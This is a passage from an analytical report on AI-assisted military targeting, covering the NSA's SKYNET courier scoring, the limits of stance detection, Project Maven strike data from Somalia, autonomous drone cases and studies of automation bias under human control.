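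The slides don't mention strikes. They call the results preliminary and measure success by how many of the top-scoring phones the NSA had already put under surveillance ("tasked"). The top 500 included 21 such phones, when chance would have produced fewer than one. An intelligence agency also has a good reason to keep a courier alive, since following one may lead to a commander. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* notes that nobody outside the agency knows whether it later refined the program or dropped it. The evidence therefore supports the claim that the NSA tried to find couriers with this software, and possibly watched people because of it, but it doesn't show that the scores alone led to killings.

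### Dialect, sarcasm and stance

A system that scores people using their posts has to interpret what they wrote, which SKYNET didn't have to do, and its misreadings add to the errors in scoring. One relevant task is stance detection, in which software classifies a text as supporting something, opposing it or doing neither.

The best software identifies a writer's stance fairly well. *StanceEval 2026* (Albalawi, Albadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition on Arabic tweets about topics that the software had not seen in training. The competition used the F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity and is 1 if there are no mistakes. The best entries scored 0.90 on tweets about women driving and 0.94 on tweets about electric cars and a school reform. Language models without special preparation scored 0.74 and 0.75, but these were older open models, so current ones would probably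 do better.

Those scores average only the "favor" and "against" classes, so they don't directly measure how well the software recognises neutral tweets. When the organisers included the neutral class, the winner's score on women driving fell from 0.90 to 0.66. This is a serious weakness for military use, because nearly everything people write in a war zone has nothing to do with supporting an armed group. Neutral tweets made up only 7 to 21 percent of each topic in the test, because the organisers had searched for relevant keywords.

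The precision formula also applies to posts. If 1 percent of posts praise an armed group, and software catches 90 percent of these but wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest, only 15 percent of the flagged posts contain praise. People who post often are also more likely to be wrongly flagged. If the software wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless posts and its errors are independent, someone with 100 harmless posts has a 63 percent chance of being flagged at least once.

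Dialect used to be an obvious weak point, and still is for some models. Altakrori, Habash and colleagues (2025) tested 19 fairly small open models in *DialectalArabicMMLU* and found large differences in performance between Arabic dialects. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) measured how well software recognises sexist comments in Egyptian, Saudi and Moroccan Arabic. Two Arabic language models had error rates 13 and 19 percentage points higher on the most dialectal quarter of the comments than on the least dialectal quarter, while GPT-5.6 Terra's was less than one point higher. *Some Dialects Are More Equal Than Others* (2026) likewise found only small losses in performance when questions contained features of less prestigious dialects.

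So a well-funded army with a current model may have little trouble with dialect as such. But a model that does well in one dialect won't necessarily do well in another. Most of the models in *What Majority Labels Hide*, which included no Palestinian comments, did worst on Egyptian ones, and the strength of the dialect didn't explain most of the gap.

A speaker's meaning is harder to interpret than the words themselves. *Beyond Fluency* (Al-Sumaidaee, Abdoli and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models on 31 tasks about Saudi idioms and social conventions. Ambiguous framing was the largest category of error, at 37 percent, while invented facts made up 11 percent. The models often missed the tone or social meaning of an expression. The test was small, but this kind of error could cause a bitter joke about a militia to be read as support for it.

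Sarcasm produced much worse results in a study of Bengali social media comments. *MultiSoc-4D* (Pramanik, Antu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok missed 75 percent of the sarcastic comments and 79 percent of the hateful ones, partly because they had been told to answer "No" when unsure. An army that told its software to answer "Yes" when unsure could instead expect many harmless comments to be marked as hostile. The models often agreed with each other, but mostly because they fell back on the same default answers, so agreement between several models is weak evidence that they are right.

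The test closest to a current war is *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), which classified Reddit posts about Israel and Gaza. A language model's labels matched a human's 87 percent of the time. Because trained people disagree about irony and mixed positions, agreement with one person doesn't establish how often the labels were correct. In *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about data centres, two human reviewers with plenty of time and no stake in the answer reached an agreement of 0.79 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best model's agreement with them averaged just above 0.6.

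None of these tests measured whether a person's stance predicts that they will fight. Stance researchers are cautious even about inferring an author's opinion from a post. *SICI* (2026) advises anyone who uses such software in sensitive settings to report its uncertainty, let people review it and "avoid inferring personal beliefs from sparse or indirect text".

### People without a record

Data from phones and platforms also leaves out people who differ from those it includes. Grothoff and Porup estimate that Pakistan had about 120 million mobile phones when the NSA scored 55 million of them. Social platforms miss even more people, including young children, many older people and anyone without a phone or a working connection. In a war, a family may disappear from the data because the power is out.

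Fighters have a particular reason to stay offline, which affects both kinds of error. If 40 percent of combatants in the invented territory leave no usable data, compared with 10 percent of everyone else, the system from the first row can mark only 16,200 combatants. It still marks 43,650 other people, so its precision falls from 36 to 27 percent. Civilians who post and call freely can still be marked by mistake, even though the system misses the most careful fighters.

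A test on platform users can't reveal this problem because the missing people aren't in the test either. Collecting more posts from the same users doesn't fix it.

### Project Maven in Somalia

Evidence from real strikes is scarce because militaries rarely disclose when they used AI. In November 2026, Airwars published one of the few attempts to measure AI's effect on strikes. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined Project Maven, a Pentagon program that began in 2017 to analyse drone footage with AI.

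The study bears only indirectly on social media. In Somalia, Maven's software searched drone video for people and vehicles, and didn't analyze posts or score people by their contacts. Any errors it made were in identifying what the video showed, though an analyst still had to decide whether the person or vehicle was a legitimate target.

According to the journalist Katrina Manson's book on Maven, the software reached a base in Somalia in December 2017. Airwars compared its records of alleged US strikes in the two years before that date with those in the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the results used for the last row of the table.

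| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reports of dead or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were 2.4 times as many strikes. Deaths per strike rose by about a third. The share of strikes that reportedly harmed civilians also rose, but the first period had only 64 strikes, so a difference of that size could easily be chance.

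The study can't establish that Maven caused either increase. Shortly before the software arrived, President Donald Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". The designation loosened rules that had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. Lower-ranking commanders could also approve strikes. These changes alone could explain the increases in strikes and deaths, and the study doesn't compare Somalia with a similar country without Maven. The number of strikes that involved Maven remains classified.

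*How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, reports that special operations troops in Somalia found AI detection software useless and disconnected it. They later used it to spot people and vehicles, and it once detected a person hiding in bushes whom human screeners had missed, but more than half of its detections were wrong. According to Manson's figures, the first models had a detection accuracy below 30 percent in new terrain and uncertain conditions. This fits a wider problem described by Simmons-Edler and colleagues, in which targeting software performs worse outside its training conditions and its users may not notice.

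The study's most defensible conclusion is therefore that there is no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm in Somalia. This matters because supporters of military AI often promise fewer civilian deaths. Software that finds more targets could make each strike more accurate while total deaths rise, but Airwars' figures show no improvement per strike either.

An accurate detection can also lead to an attack on the wrong people. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor, Barakat, later said he and two friends were on their way home from work at an olive press. Both friends died, and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. If his account is right, the attack hit the wrong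 people, but the case would still count as a success in a test of detection accuracy because the software correctly detected a vehicle.

The casualty figures also have weaknesses. Airwars relies on local reports, which it grades by quality. Foreign forces other than the Americans also bomb Somalia, and Airwars may attribute some of their strikes to the United States because its criteria are broad, according to an analysis in Hiiraan Online, a Somali news site. The 25 and 79 deaths total 104, but the lower estimate in Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* is only 91 for the entire campaign since 2007. That estimate is lower because it covers only incidents with fair or confirmed reporting, while the study presumably includes weaker reports.

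US forces have confirmed only five civilian deaths in Somalia, which is probably a large undercount. The Intercept (2020) found that US Africa Command acknowledged no civilian casualties there for 2019, although it had internally tracked reports of at least 18 civilians killed or wounded in the first half of that year.

Palantir, which built Maven's main software platform, responded to questions about the study by saying its technology is critical to deterrence and the protection of civilians, but it gave no error rates. The published article contains no response from the Pentagon. Africa Command stopped releasing casualty estimates and civilian harm assessments in 2025, according to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026), so there is no official count to compare with local reports of the 2026 strikes.

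## Passing a target to a weapon that acts on its own

An autonomous weapon can't directly use a list of suspected combatants, however accurate the list is. Lavender's scores summarise people's phone records and contacts, while a drone's camera captures roofs, vehicles and figures from above.

### From a score to something a sensor can find

Suppose software gives one man a threat score of 85 out of 100 and his neighbour a score of 12. The two men may look the same to a camera and give off the same body heat. To direct a weapon at the first man, someone would have to give it the location of the house where he sleeps, a description of the car he drives, his phone's signal or a picture of his face. The weapon then checks only whether it has found the right house, car, phone or face, not whether the man is a combatant.

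Software already does part of this conversion. Israel's Gospel system reportedly compares phone, image and location data before it alerts an analyst, for instance to confirm that a flagged phone number is at a particular address. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, gives this example and argues that weapons will do much less of this work. A drone carries far less computing power than a headquarters, so Sari expects it to handle only tasks late in the process, such as matching an object against a target profile. If so, headquarters will still analyze the social media posts and send the weapon only the conclusion.

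The conclusion usually arrives without its uncertainty, because a set of coordinates doesn't include the chance that the person living there is a fighter. In the invented territory with 30,000 combatants among a million adults, only 36 percent of the people whom the software marked were combatants. Suppose that a weapon finds the marked person 95 percent of the time and otherwise hits a civilian. The share of its attacks that hit combatants would be

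0.36 × 0.95 = 0.34, or 34 percent.

A perfect weapon would raise this only to 36 percent. The manufacturer could truthfully advertise a weapon as 95 percent accurate even if two thirds of the people it killed were civilians.

Article 36, a British non-profit that shares its name with the treaty article on weapons reviews, doubts in a 2019 policy note that the weapon could correct the list by judging for itself who is a combatant. Sensors capture contours, features and gestures, which are only "proxy indicators" for a person. The group argues that detecting a gun wouldn't be enough to make its carrier a valid target, even with added data on clothing, height and location. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) is more optimistic about armies in uniform, since software can learn to recognise uniforms. But members of armed groups often wear civilian clothes, and farmers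 may carry rifles to defend their land.

### What people decide and what they leave to the machine

Sari describes target selection in military doctrine as a series of filters. Under NATO's procedure for planned attacks, staff develop a file on each candidate target, validate the target as lawful and rank it against others. Just before the attack, the crew must confirm that the object in front of it is the one on the list. People who give a target to an autonomous weapon do some of this filtering and leave the rest to the machine. How much they leave depends largely on the form in which they give it the target.

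**A location.** People have chosen a particular place, and the weapon only has to reach it. A bomb that steers to coordinates doesn't select a target, so it isn't autonomous in the relevant sense. It also can't detect that a school bus has stopped nearby since someone last checked. Posts can supply locations fairly easily, so this is the most natural way for social media data to reach a weapon.

**An area with a time limit.** People decide that anything of a certain kind within a boundary is a target for a certain period, and the machine chooses which of those things to attack and when. The most extreme reported example is a 2024 Ukrainian trial in which drones flew to the front with no video feed or other link. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes the drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who told *New Scientist*, "Everything it sees will be killed." By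 this account, people had decided on the area and almost nothing else.

Kokhanovskyy, who owns the company that made the drones, says the company has not repeated the trial. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the trial and officially does not field such systems, according to Small Wars Journal (2026).

An army could reduce the danger to civilians by keeping them out of the area. Article 36 warns that this can reverse the burden of proof, because anyone who stays may be expected to show they are not a target. A mistaken post could similarly endanger everyone still living in a district if it led an army to treat the district as enemy-held.

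When the target is **a class of object**, people choose a type, such as a model of truck, and normally an area, and the machine determines which individual truck to attack. States disagree about who selects the target in this case. Sari explains that "selection" can mean only the machine's search for a particular truck, or can also include the earlier human choice of trucks as a category. Social media matters less here, though analysts might learn from posts which vehicles a unit drives.

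One of the four forms a target can take is the likeness of a particular person. People have already chosen whom to kill, and the weapon checks whether a face it detects belongs to that person. This form is the most directly connected to social media, where most people's faces are easy to find.

A drone looking for one named man is also the hardest case to classify. Under Pentagon Directive 3000.09, which Sari quotes, a weapon is semi-autonomous if it is meant to attack only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. The drone might fit that definition, but if it mistakes someone else for the man, it attacks a person nobody selected.

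False matches could happen quite often. In the US government test described earlier, one algorithm falsely matched young men born in Poland about once in 24,000 comparisons and young men born in Ghana about once in 1,550. If the drone compared 1,000 young men in a town with one stored face, the chance of at least one false match would be about 4 percent at the rate for Poland and 48 percent at the rate for Ghana. If the target had already left town, every match would be false.

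### Three tests for a complete link

To show that social media data guided an autonomous weapon, evidence would have to establish three things about the same attack:

1. Social media data affected the selection of the target.
2. No person assessed the particular target before the attack.
3. The weapon itself selected and engaged the target.

The second and third can each occur without the other. If a supervisor watches an autonomous weapon's video and has time to judge the target it selected, a person has assessed that target. A crew may also use a bomb that does not select targets to strike an address from a list that nobody checked.

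The 2015 American strike on an Islamic State building meets only the first test. A social media post drew the airmen's attention to the building, but they investigated it, and people directed the bombs to their target.

Lavender is harder to judge on the second test, because officers say they barely checked its targets before approving them, while the Israeli military says analysts verify every one. David Kovar, a specialist in AI and cyber security with US defence contracts, told The National (*Data-driven deaths*, 2025) that Israel "really weren't putting humans in the loop to validate" its targets. The third test is easier, because the reports describe the air force attacking targets that officers had approved, not weapons choosing their own.

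### Kargu-2 in Libya

In 2021, commentators debated whether an autonomous weapon had killed people for the first time. The debate arose from two sentences by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitored an arms embargo. The panel described how Turkish-backed forces of the Tripoli government pursued supply convoys and retreating troops of the rival commander Khalifa Haftar in 2020. It wrote that combat drones "or" lethal autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that explodes near its target, had "hunted down and remotely engaged" the convoys and troops.

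The "or" leaves unclear which weapon attacked whom. The panel then writes that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" to an operator. That describes their programming, but the passage gives no date, place or victim for an attack in this mode. The "significant casualties" in the next paragraph refer to Haftar's Russian-made air-defence systems.

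The Lieber Institute likewise concludes that the panel does not say for certain that the weapons killed anyone while unsupervised. An operator can also fly the Kargu-2 manually. Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* reports that the manufacturer, STM, denied that the drone could strike autonomously. STM had a commercial interest in denying this, so its statement doesn't settle whether the drone can.

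The panel mentions intercepted signals and surveillance drones as the Tripoli forces' sources of intelligence. A footnote cites social media commentary, but as one of the panel's own sources on the fighting.

### Zaporizhzhia, 6 July 2026

The evidence for the Russian attack in Zaporizhzhia, in southeastern Ukraine, is much stronger. A small Molniya drone flew towards a gas station, crashed into a wall and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48.

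The original investigation, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), appeared in the *New York Times* in August. Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage concluded that people had programmed the drone to fly to a particular gas station. They said that once it was close, the drone selected its exact target by itself, most likely propane tanks, which it had been trained to recognise.

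The investigators had several reasons to think so. The drones had cameras but no antennas, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) adds that about six flew together without transmitting radio signals. The wreckage contained a Jetson Orin, a small commercial computer made by Nvidia. Its contents were not encrypted, so the investigators could see the terrain images the drone used to stay on course and code that showed which types of target it was trained to attack.

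Only the code bears directly on target selection, and the public account of it comes from Ukrainian officials, whose country is at war with Russia. The terrain images concern navigation. The missing antenna shows that no pilot was steering, but a drone that flies to stored coordinates doesn't need a pilot either.

*Times* reporters photographed the computers in two drones that had not exploded, and Nvidia confirmed their model. Meduza points out that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. So there is good evidence that Russia has been testing such drones, but somewhat weaker evidence about what this one did.

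Other reports make the investigators' account more believable. Three days before the attack, *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* (Zakharchenko, 2026) described AI-enabled Molniya drones over the city. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* reports that another Russian drone, the V2U, also lacks the parts an operator would need to control it and appears to select targets independently. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the same Washington think tank, told Kramer that the attack would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

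The drone hit a wall before reaching the propane tanks, and it isn't clear whether it had already selected one as its target. Neither a person nor the drone seems to have selected the three people who died, and their deaths may have resulted from a navigation error rather than a poor choice of target.

Nothing in these reports connects the attack to social media. Local air-defence officials say that Russia has aimed its test drones at gas stations and military recruitment centres, and Kramer writes that the reason is unclear. Gas stations are marked on ordinary maps, so Russia wouldn't have needed social media posts to find them.

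Ukraine has tested similar weapons. In *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*, former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov describes strikes in Russian-occupied Crimea by a drone that chooses its own targets without a radio link. He says Ukraine has not mass-produced it. Meduza knows of no reported deaths from those strikes.

### No documented case passes all three

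| Case | Did social media data affect the selection? | Did the attack go ahead without a person assessing the particular target? | Did the weapon select and engage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US strike on an Islamic State building, 2015 | Yes | No, airmen investigated the building | No |
| Lavender in Gaza, as officers describe it | Plausibly, to an unknown extent | Disputed, since people approved targets but reportedly checked very little | No |
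| Kargu-2 in Libya, 2020 | No evidence | Unclear | Possibly, but without a confirmed attack |
| Ukrainian trial, 2024, as the developer describes it | No evidence | Yes | Yes |
| Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia, 2026 | No evidence | Partly, since people chose the gas station but not the tank | Probably, though it hit a wall first |

None of these cases passes all three tests, and no other publicly documented case is known to. This is only weak evidence that no such case has occurred, because wreckage can't reveal why people sent a weapon to a particular address, even when it shows that the weapon had no antenna and was trained to recognise propane tanks. The public knows that a post led to the 2015 strike only because a general boasted about it.

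A complete link also wouldn't require new technology. If an officer read a post about a fuel depot and sent a drone like the one in Zaporizhzhia to attack it, the case would meet the first and third tests. The second would depend on whether "the particular target" means the depot, which the officer assessed, or the fuel tank, which the drone picked. Such a case would look much less dramatic than the robot army in Nafeez Ahmed's 2016 article, and investigators could easily miss it.

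### Britain's targeting web

Britain is openly building a network, called the Digital Targeting Web, to carry data from many sources to many weapons. The government laboratory Dstl says in *Building the Digital Targeting Web* that it will connect "sensors", "deciders" and "effectors". An effector is whatever acts on the target, such as a missile or a jammer. UK Parliament POST, which advises members of Parliament on science, describes the web as a series of connected systems, with the first elements due in 2026. The first version has been tested in Norway with the UK Commando Force, according to Janes.

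The most detailed official description is the UK Ministry of Defence's *The Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* (2026), which sets out problems for companies to solve. The UK Ministry of Defence published it on 20 March 2026 as the basis for a year of talks with industry, so it states what the ministry wants and not what it has. Several of its requests bear on the path from posts to weapons:

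- Software should automatically collect open-source intelligence, surveillance data and other material into "one data feed" to improve targeting.
- It "must automatically identify targets using all-source data" and present them to users.
- British targeting data should pass "direct to allied effector", in an order set by priority.
- Commanders should get "tailored targeting approaches" against unconventional threats, including disinformation campaigns.

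The request for a single feed doesn't mention social media, though open-source intelligence ordinarily includes public posts. The item on disinformation is more closely related to social media. But military "targeting" also covers non-violent measures, and the same passage lists information operations and cyberattacks, so the item doesn't imply that Britain plans to bomb people who post propaganda.

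The ministry's document, which tells companies what to build, also requires people to stay involved, but with the job of "augmenting decision making rather than taking the decisions". Read literally, this badly worded requirement would leave the decisions to the machine. The ministry probably meant that the AI should do the augmenting, because in the accompanying scenario human operators validate what the AI produces.

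Asgard, a separate programme, is also officially for decision support. In January 2026 the ministry named 26 companies that will develop "decision-supporting capabilities" for it over four years, according to Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems*. Critics told the magazine that faster targeting decisions would lead to more civilian casualties.

MiGFlug's *The UK's Drones Won't Always Ask Permission to Fire* (2026) reports that, under Britain's Defence Investment Plan of 30 June 2026, some future weapons will make targeting decisions without a human authorising each strike. MiGFlug, an aviation website, paraphrases the plan, so the exact commitment is uncertain. The plan also gives £1.8 billion to the targeting web and £5 billion to drones, according to *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes*, a summary by the campaign group Drone Wars UK.

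These descriptions don't say that the web will send open-source intelligence to weapons that act without approval. Assuming that it will because both appear in one plan would repeat Ahmed's mistake of treating two items as a single project. But the case for a link is stronger for Britain than the one Ahmed made from the Pentagon slides, because the web's stated purpose is to connect intelligence to weapons. If Britain fields such weapons and connects them to the web, only British rules and the software's design would prevent a social media post from shaping an attack that no person had reviewed.

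The web is also far from finished. RUSI's *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, published in November 2026, argues that the concept is strong but that its success depends on organisations, technology and trust working together.

### American systems that join data and weapons

In the United States, the best-known systems of this kind still have a person between the data and the weapon, at least officially. Sari counts both Project Maven and Lattice, made by the arms company Anduril, as decision support. Maven, which searched drone video in Somalia, also analyses satellite images and other intelligence. Lattice combines data from many sensors into a shared picture of the battlefield. Neither description mentions social media.

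Anduril says that its Lattice software connects thousands of sensors and effectors "to accelerate complex kill chains at machine speed". Sari's classification depends on a person making at least one decision between the software's output and the use of force. If a customer removed that decision for some targets, much of the rest of the kill chain would already be in place.

American policy doesn't, in principle, rule out passing a target to a weapon that acts on its own. Directive 3000.09, as quoted by the Australian Army website The Cove, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander could arguably exercise that judgment by choosing an area and a class of object, without seeing the individual target.

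Palantir, which supplies Maven's main software, says that its products don't make lethal decisions and that people select and approve the targets. The American campaign against Iran made that human review harder. Staff had to reassess and approve more than a thousand potential targets, according to a Bloomberg investigation quoted in Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing*. Matching sites from the military's target library took days, compared with weeks or months in earlier conflicts.

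## What human control requires when software proposes the target

An officer can approve every strike without being able to check the evidence behind any of them. Rules written for autonomous weapons only partly address this problem, because their main purpose is to ensure that a person decides. When software proposes a target, a person still officially decides, but may do so just by accepting a number the software produced.

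### From a campaign phrase to five requirements

Article 36, a British non-profit, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013, when it called for such control over every individual attack. The British government had promised that its weapons would always be under human control, and Article 36 wanted it to explain what that meant. The word "meaningful" is meant to exclude control that is only literal, such as that of someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on.

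Later that year, Article 36 sent diplomats a memorandum with three demands. First, the people responsible for an attack should have enough information about the target area, the likely effects and why anything had been suggested as a target. Second, a person should have to take a positive action to start the attack. Third, those who assessed the information and carried out the attack should be accountable for the outcome. The demand for reasons matters most for decision support because it already covers targets suggested by someone or something else.

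American officials prefer the term "appropriate" human judgment. *A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026), a US Army War College monograph, describes meaningful human control as involvement in the whole process that leads to an attack. It describes appropriate human judgment as a more permissive concept that concerns the critical parts of that process.

Accounts of meaningful human control now usually include five elements. Most of these accounts are about autonomous weapons, so the last column of the table adapts the elements to decision support.

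| Element | For an autonomous weapon | For a target that software proposes |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the system | The user knows what the sensors will match and how they fail | The reviewer knows what raised the score and how often such scores are wrong |
| Judging the particular attack | The user has assessed what is likely to be in the search area | The reviewer sees evidence about this person or place as well as the score |
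| Limits on time and area | The weapon stops searching after a set period or at a boundary | The proposal expires unless someone finds fresh evidence |
| Ability to intervene | Someone can call off the weapon | Someone has the time and authority to reject the proposal |
| Accountability | A known person answers for the launch | Records show who supplied, scored and approved the target |

An expiry date would be the easiest of these elements to add to existing software, and it would prevent some attacks based on outdated posts. The first two elements are much harder to meet because they require evidence that the software may not display and error rates that perhaps nobody has measured.

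An army could check for these things before it buys the software. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) examines how the Pentagon acquires software, using an imagined targeting program as one of its cases. The program's manager would have to follow general principles on responsible AI. But the process has no fixed mechanism to verify, before the program moves from planning to execution, that people can meaningfully oversee it, so oversight depends heavily on the individual manager.

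### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two more demanding conditions, tracking and tracing, in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarises them, tracking means that the system's behaviour responds to the human's reasons, and tracing means that the behaviour leads back to a person who understood the system and could influence it, so that someone is responsible. Neither condition requires a person to operate the system at the moment of attack, and a system can fail both even when a person launches the attack.

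Christo, the fictional suspect whom software rated seven out of ten as a likely soldier, shows how such software can fail at tracking. The army's reason to attack him would be that he fights for the enemy, but its software responds to his followers, likes and phone calls, which are only loosely connected to that reason. Suppose he has never been a soldier and has all these contacts because his cousin is in the enemy army. His records don't include that explanation, so his score stays at seven. If he had been a soldier but left last month, his old connections would keep his score up. If he bought a used phone from a soldier, his score might rise although nothing relevant had changed.

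An army could test the software before using it. It could take people whose status changed on a known date, such as fighters who surrendered, and measure whether and how quickly their scores fell. It could also add an innocent explanation to a file, such as a job as an ambulance dispatcher, and see whether the score changed. If the score didn't change in either case, the software would be tracking old associations and not the reason for the attack.

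Tracing has a different problem in Christo's case, because so many people contributed that each could honestly say the important judgment was made elsewhere. Intelligence officers labelled the known soldiers, engineers trained the model, a commander chose seven as the cut-off, and an analyst confirmed the rating in three minutes. The analyst knew something about Christo but not how much weight the model had given each item, and the engineers, who could have looked up the weights, had never heard of him.

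*Algorithmic Targeting in the Iranian–Israeli Confrontation* (2026) discusses the "responsibility gap", the difficulty of holding anyone responsible when algorithms help choose a target. In Christo's case, the gap comes more from an ordinary division of labour than from the machine's independence. The commander who chose the cut-off is probably the best person to hold responsible, because that choice largely determines how many civilians end up on the list. But the commander can choose responsibly only if someone has measured and reported the error rate.

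Software can meet one condition without the other. If a commander knows the scores are poor and uses them anyway, responsibility is easy to trace, but the scores still don't track the right reasons. A post about a building usually makes both conditions easier to meet. If the fighters move out, a drone can film the empty site, and an officer can cancel the strike for a reason everyone involved understands.

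### Twenty seconds for each target

One of the officers who described Lavender, the Israeli system that scored Gaza's residents, normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target, according to the passage Longreads (2024) reproduces. In that time an officer could read a name and listen to a few seconds of a recording, but couldn't find out whether a suspicious phone number belonged to a commander or a relative.

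*Signals in the Noise* (2026) uses this case to argue that a human who is present may not be in control. It cites researchers Bode and Watts' warning that "human in the loop" could come to mean someone who presses a confirmation button with little insight into what the system is doing. By the standard of the five elements, the officers were able to intervene by refusing a target, but they had little of the understanding needed to do so well.

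Lavender marked up to 37,000 people. Checking all of them at 20 seconds each would take one person about 206 hours, or three weeks of ten-hour days. A better review, at an hour each, would take 37,000 hours, which 100 analysts could complete in 37 ten-hour days. The army could have begun its strikes with the names already checked, so the delay would have been shorter. This weakens the argument by Neustein, who defends Lavender, that there was no time for manual work, although the army might have struggled to find 100 more analysts with good Arabic.

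The Israeli military disputes the officers' account. Outside researchers Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, also call the early reports that operators had only seconds for review "likely incorrect". They cite a *Washington Post* investigation from December 2024 and conclude that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders accepted under the rules of engagement.

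Both accounts could be partly true, because a commander can set rules that allow a 20-second check. If Kahn and colleagues are right, though, the main failure of control happened earlier, when commanders decided how much uncertainty to accept. Giving every officer ten more minutes wouldn't correct that decision.

More time helps the reviewer only if they have evidence that the software did not have, such as the content of the calls or recent footage of the person.

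Time pressure is worse in a cockpit. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* imagines a pilot who supervises armed drones and receives a list of targets from their software. One entry is a mislabeled civilian aircraft, and the pilot misses the error in the rush. In this thought experiment, the review would fail even if the pilot had full authority to reject any target.

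### Following wrong advice and rejecting right advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject that output even when it is reliable. Both have led to deaths. In 2003, errors in the American Patriot missile system's tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people, and the crews' organisation had made the automated settings its normal practice. In 1988, the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the output. Training officers to distrust machines would therefore be too simple a solution.

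In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries respond to such advice. For each of ten aircraft, participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They then received a recommendation, which was correct or incorrect at random, and could change their answer. Some were told that the adviser was a human analyst and others that it was an AI algorithm, and the adviser had either passed extensive testing or was still in training.

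People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had an estimated 20 percent chance of switching answers after AI advice. The estimate was 25 percent for people with a moderate background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, while more knowledge makes them careful. The evidence is suggestive but not strong. People could switch to the right answer, so these estimates measure reliance on AI rather than error, and only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

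People who were better at the task also switched their answers less often after AI advice. Those who had identified no aircraft correctly in practice switched more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those with perfect scores. An analyst who speaks the local dialect may therefore be less likely to accept a bad translation than one who only understands how translation software works.

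In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of trials and civilians in 9.0 percent. Those are percentages of all trials, including those in which the advice was right. When the researchers looked only at trials with wrong advice and adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI, the estimates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians.

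That is good news about the cadets, who also switched almost twice as often when the adviser had passed extensive testing. Military education may be the reason, but the study can't separate its effect from other differences between people who choose West Point and people who don't. The civilians also took the test three years earlier, when fewer people had used AI.

The same study reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, but this figure probably overstates distrust. Since only about half of the trials offered correct advice, it would mean that people refused such advice roughly nine times out of ten. The figure more likely includes people who had already given the right answer and had no reason to switch. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't fully distinguish distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer.

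### When nobody can check the answer

The results are much worse when people can't check the advice. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, ran two simulations of drone warfare. Participants saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, all marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants had to recall the symbol, hear a robot's opinion, decide again, and choose whether to fire a missile. The robot agreed or disagreed at random. It had told participants it could make mistakes, and the experimenters had shown them pictures of civilians, including children, to make the stakes vivid.

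| | Undergraduates | US adults online |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Correct before the robot's advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed the decision to kill or spare when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

After a disagreement, the online group's identifications were less accurate than chance. The robot's appearance made little difference. In the second experiment, a plain machine that displayed its assessment in a text box still changed people's identifications 65 percent of the time.

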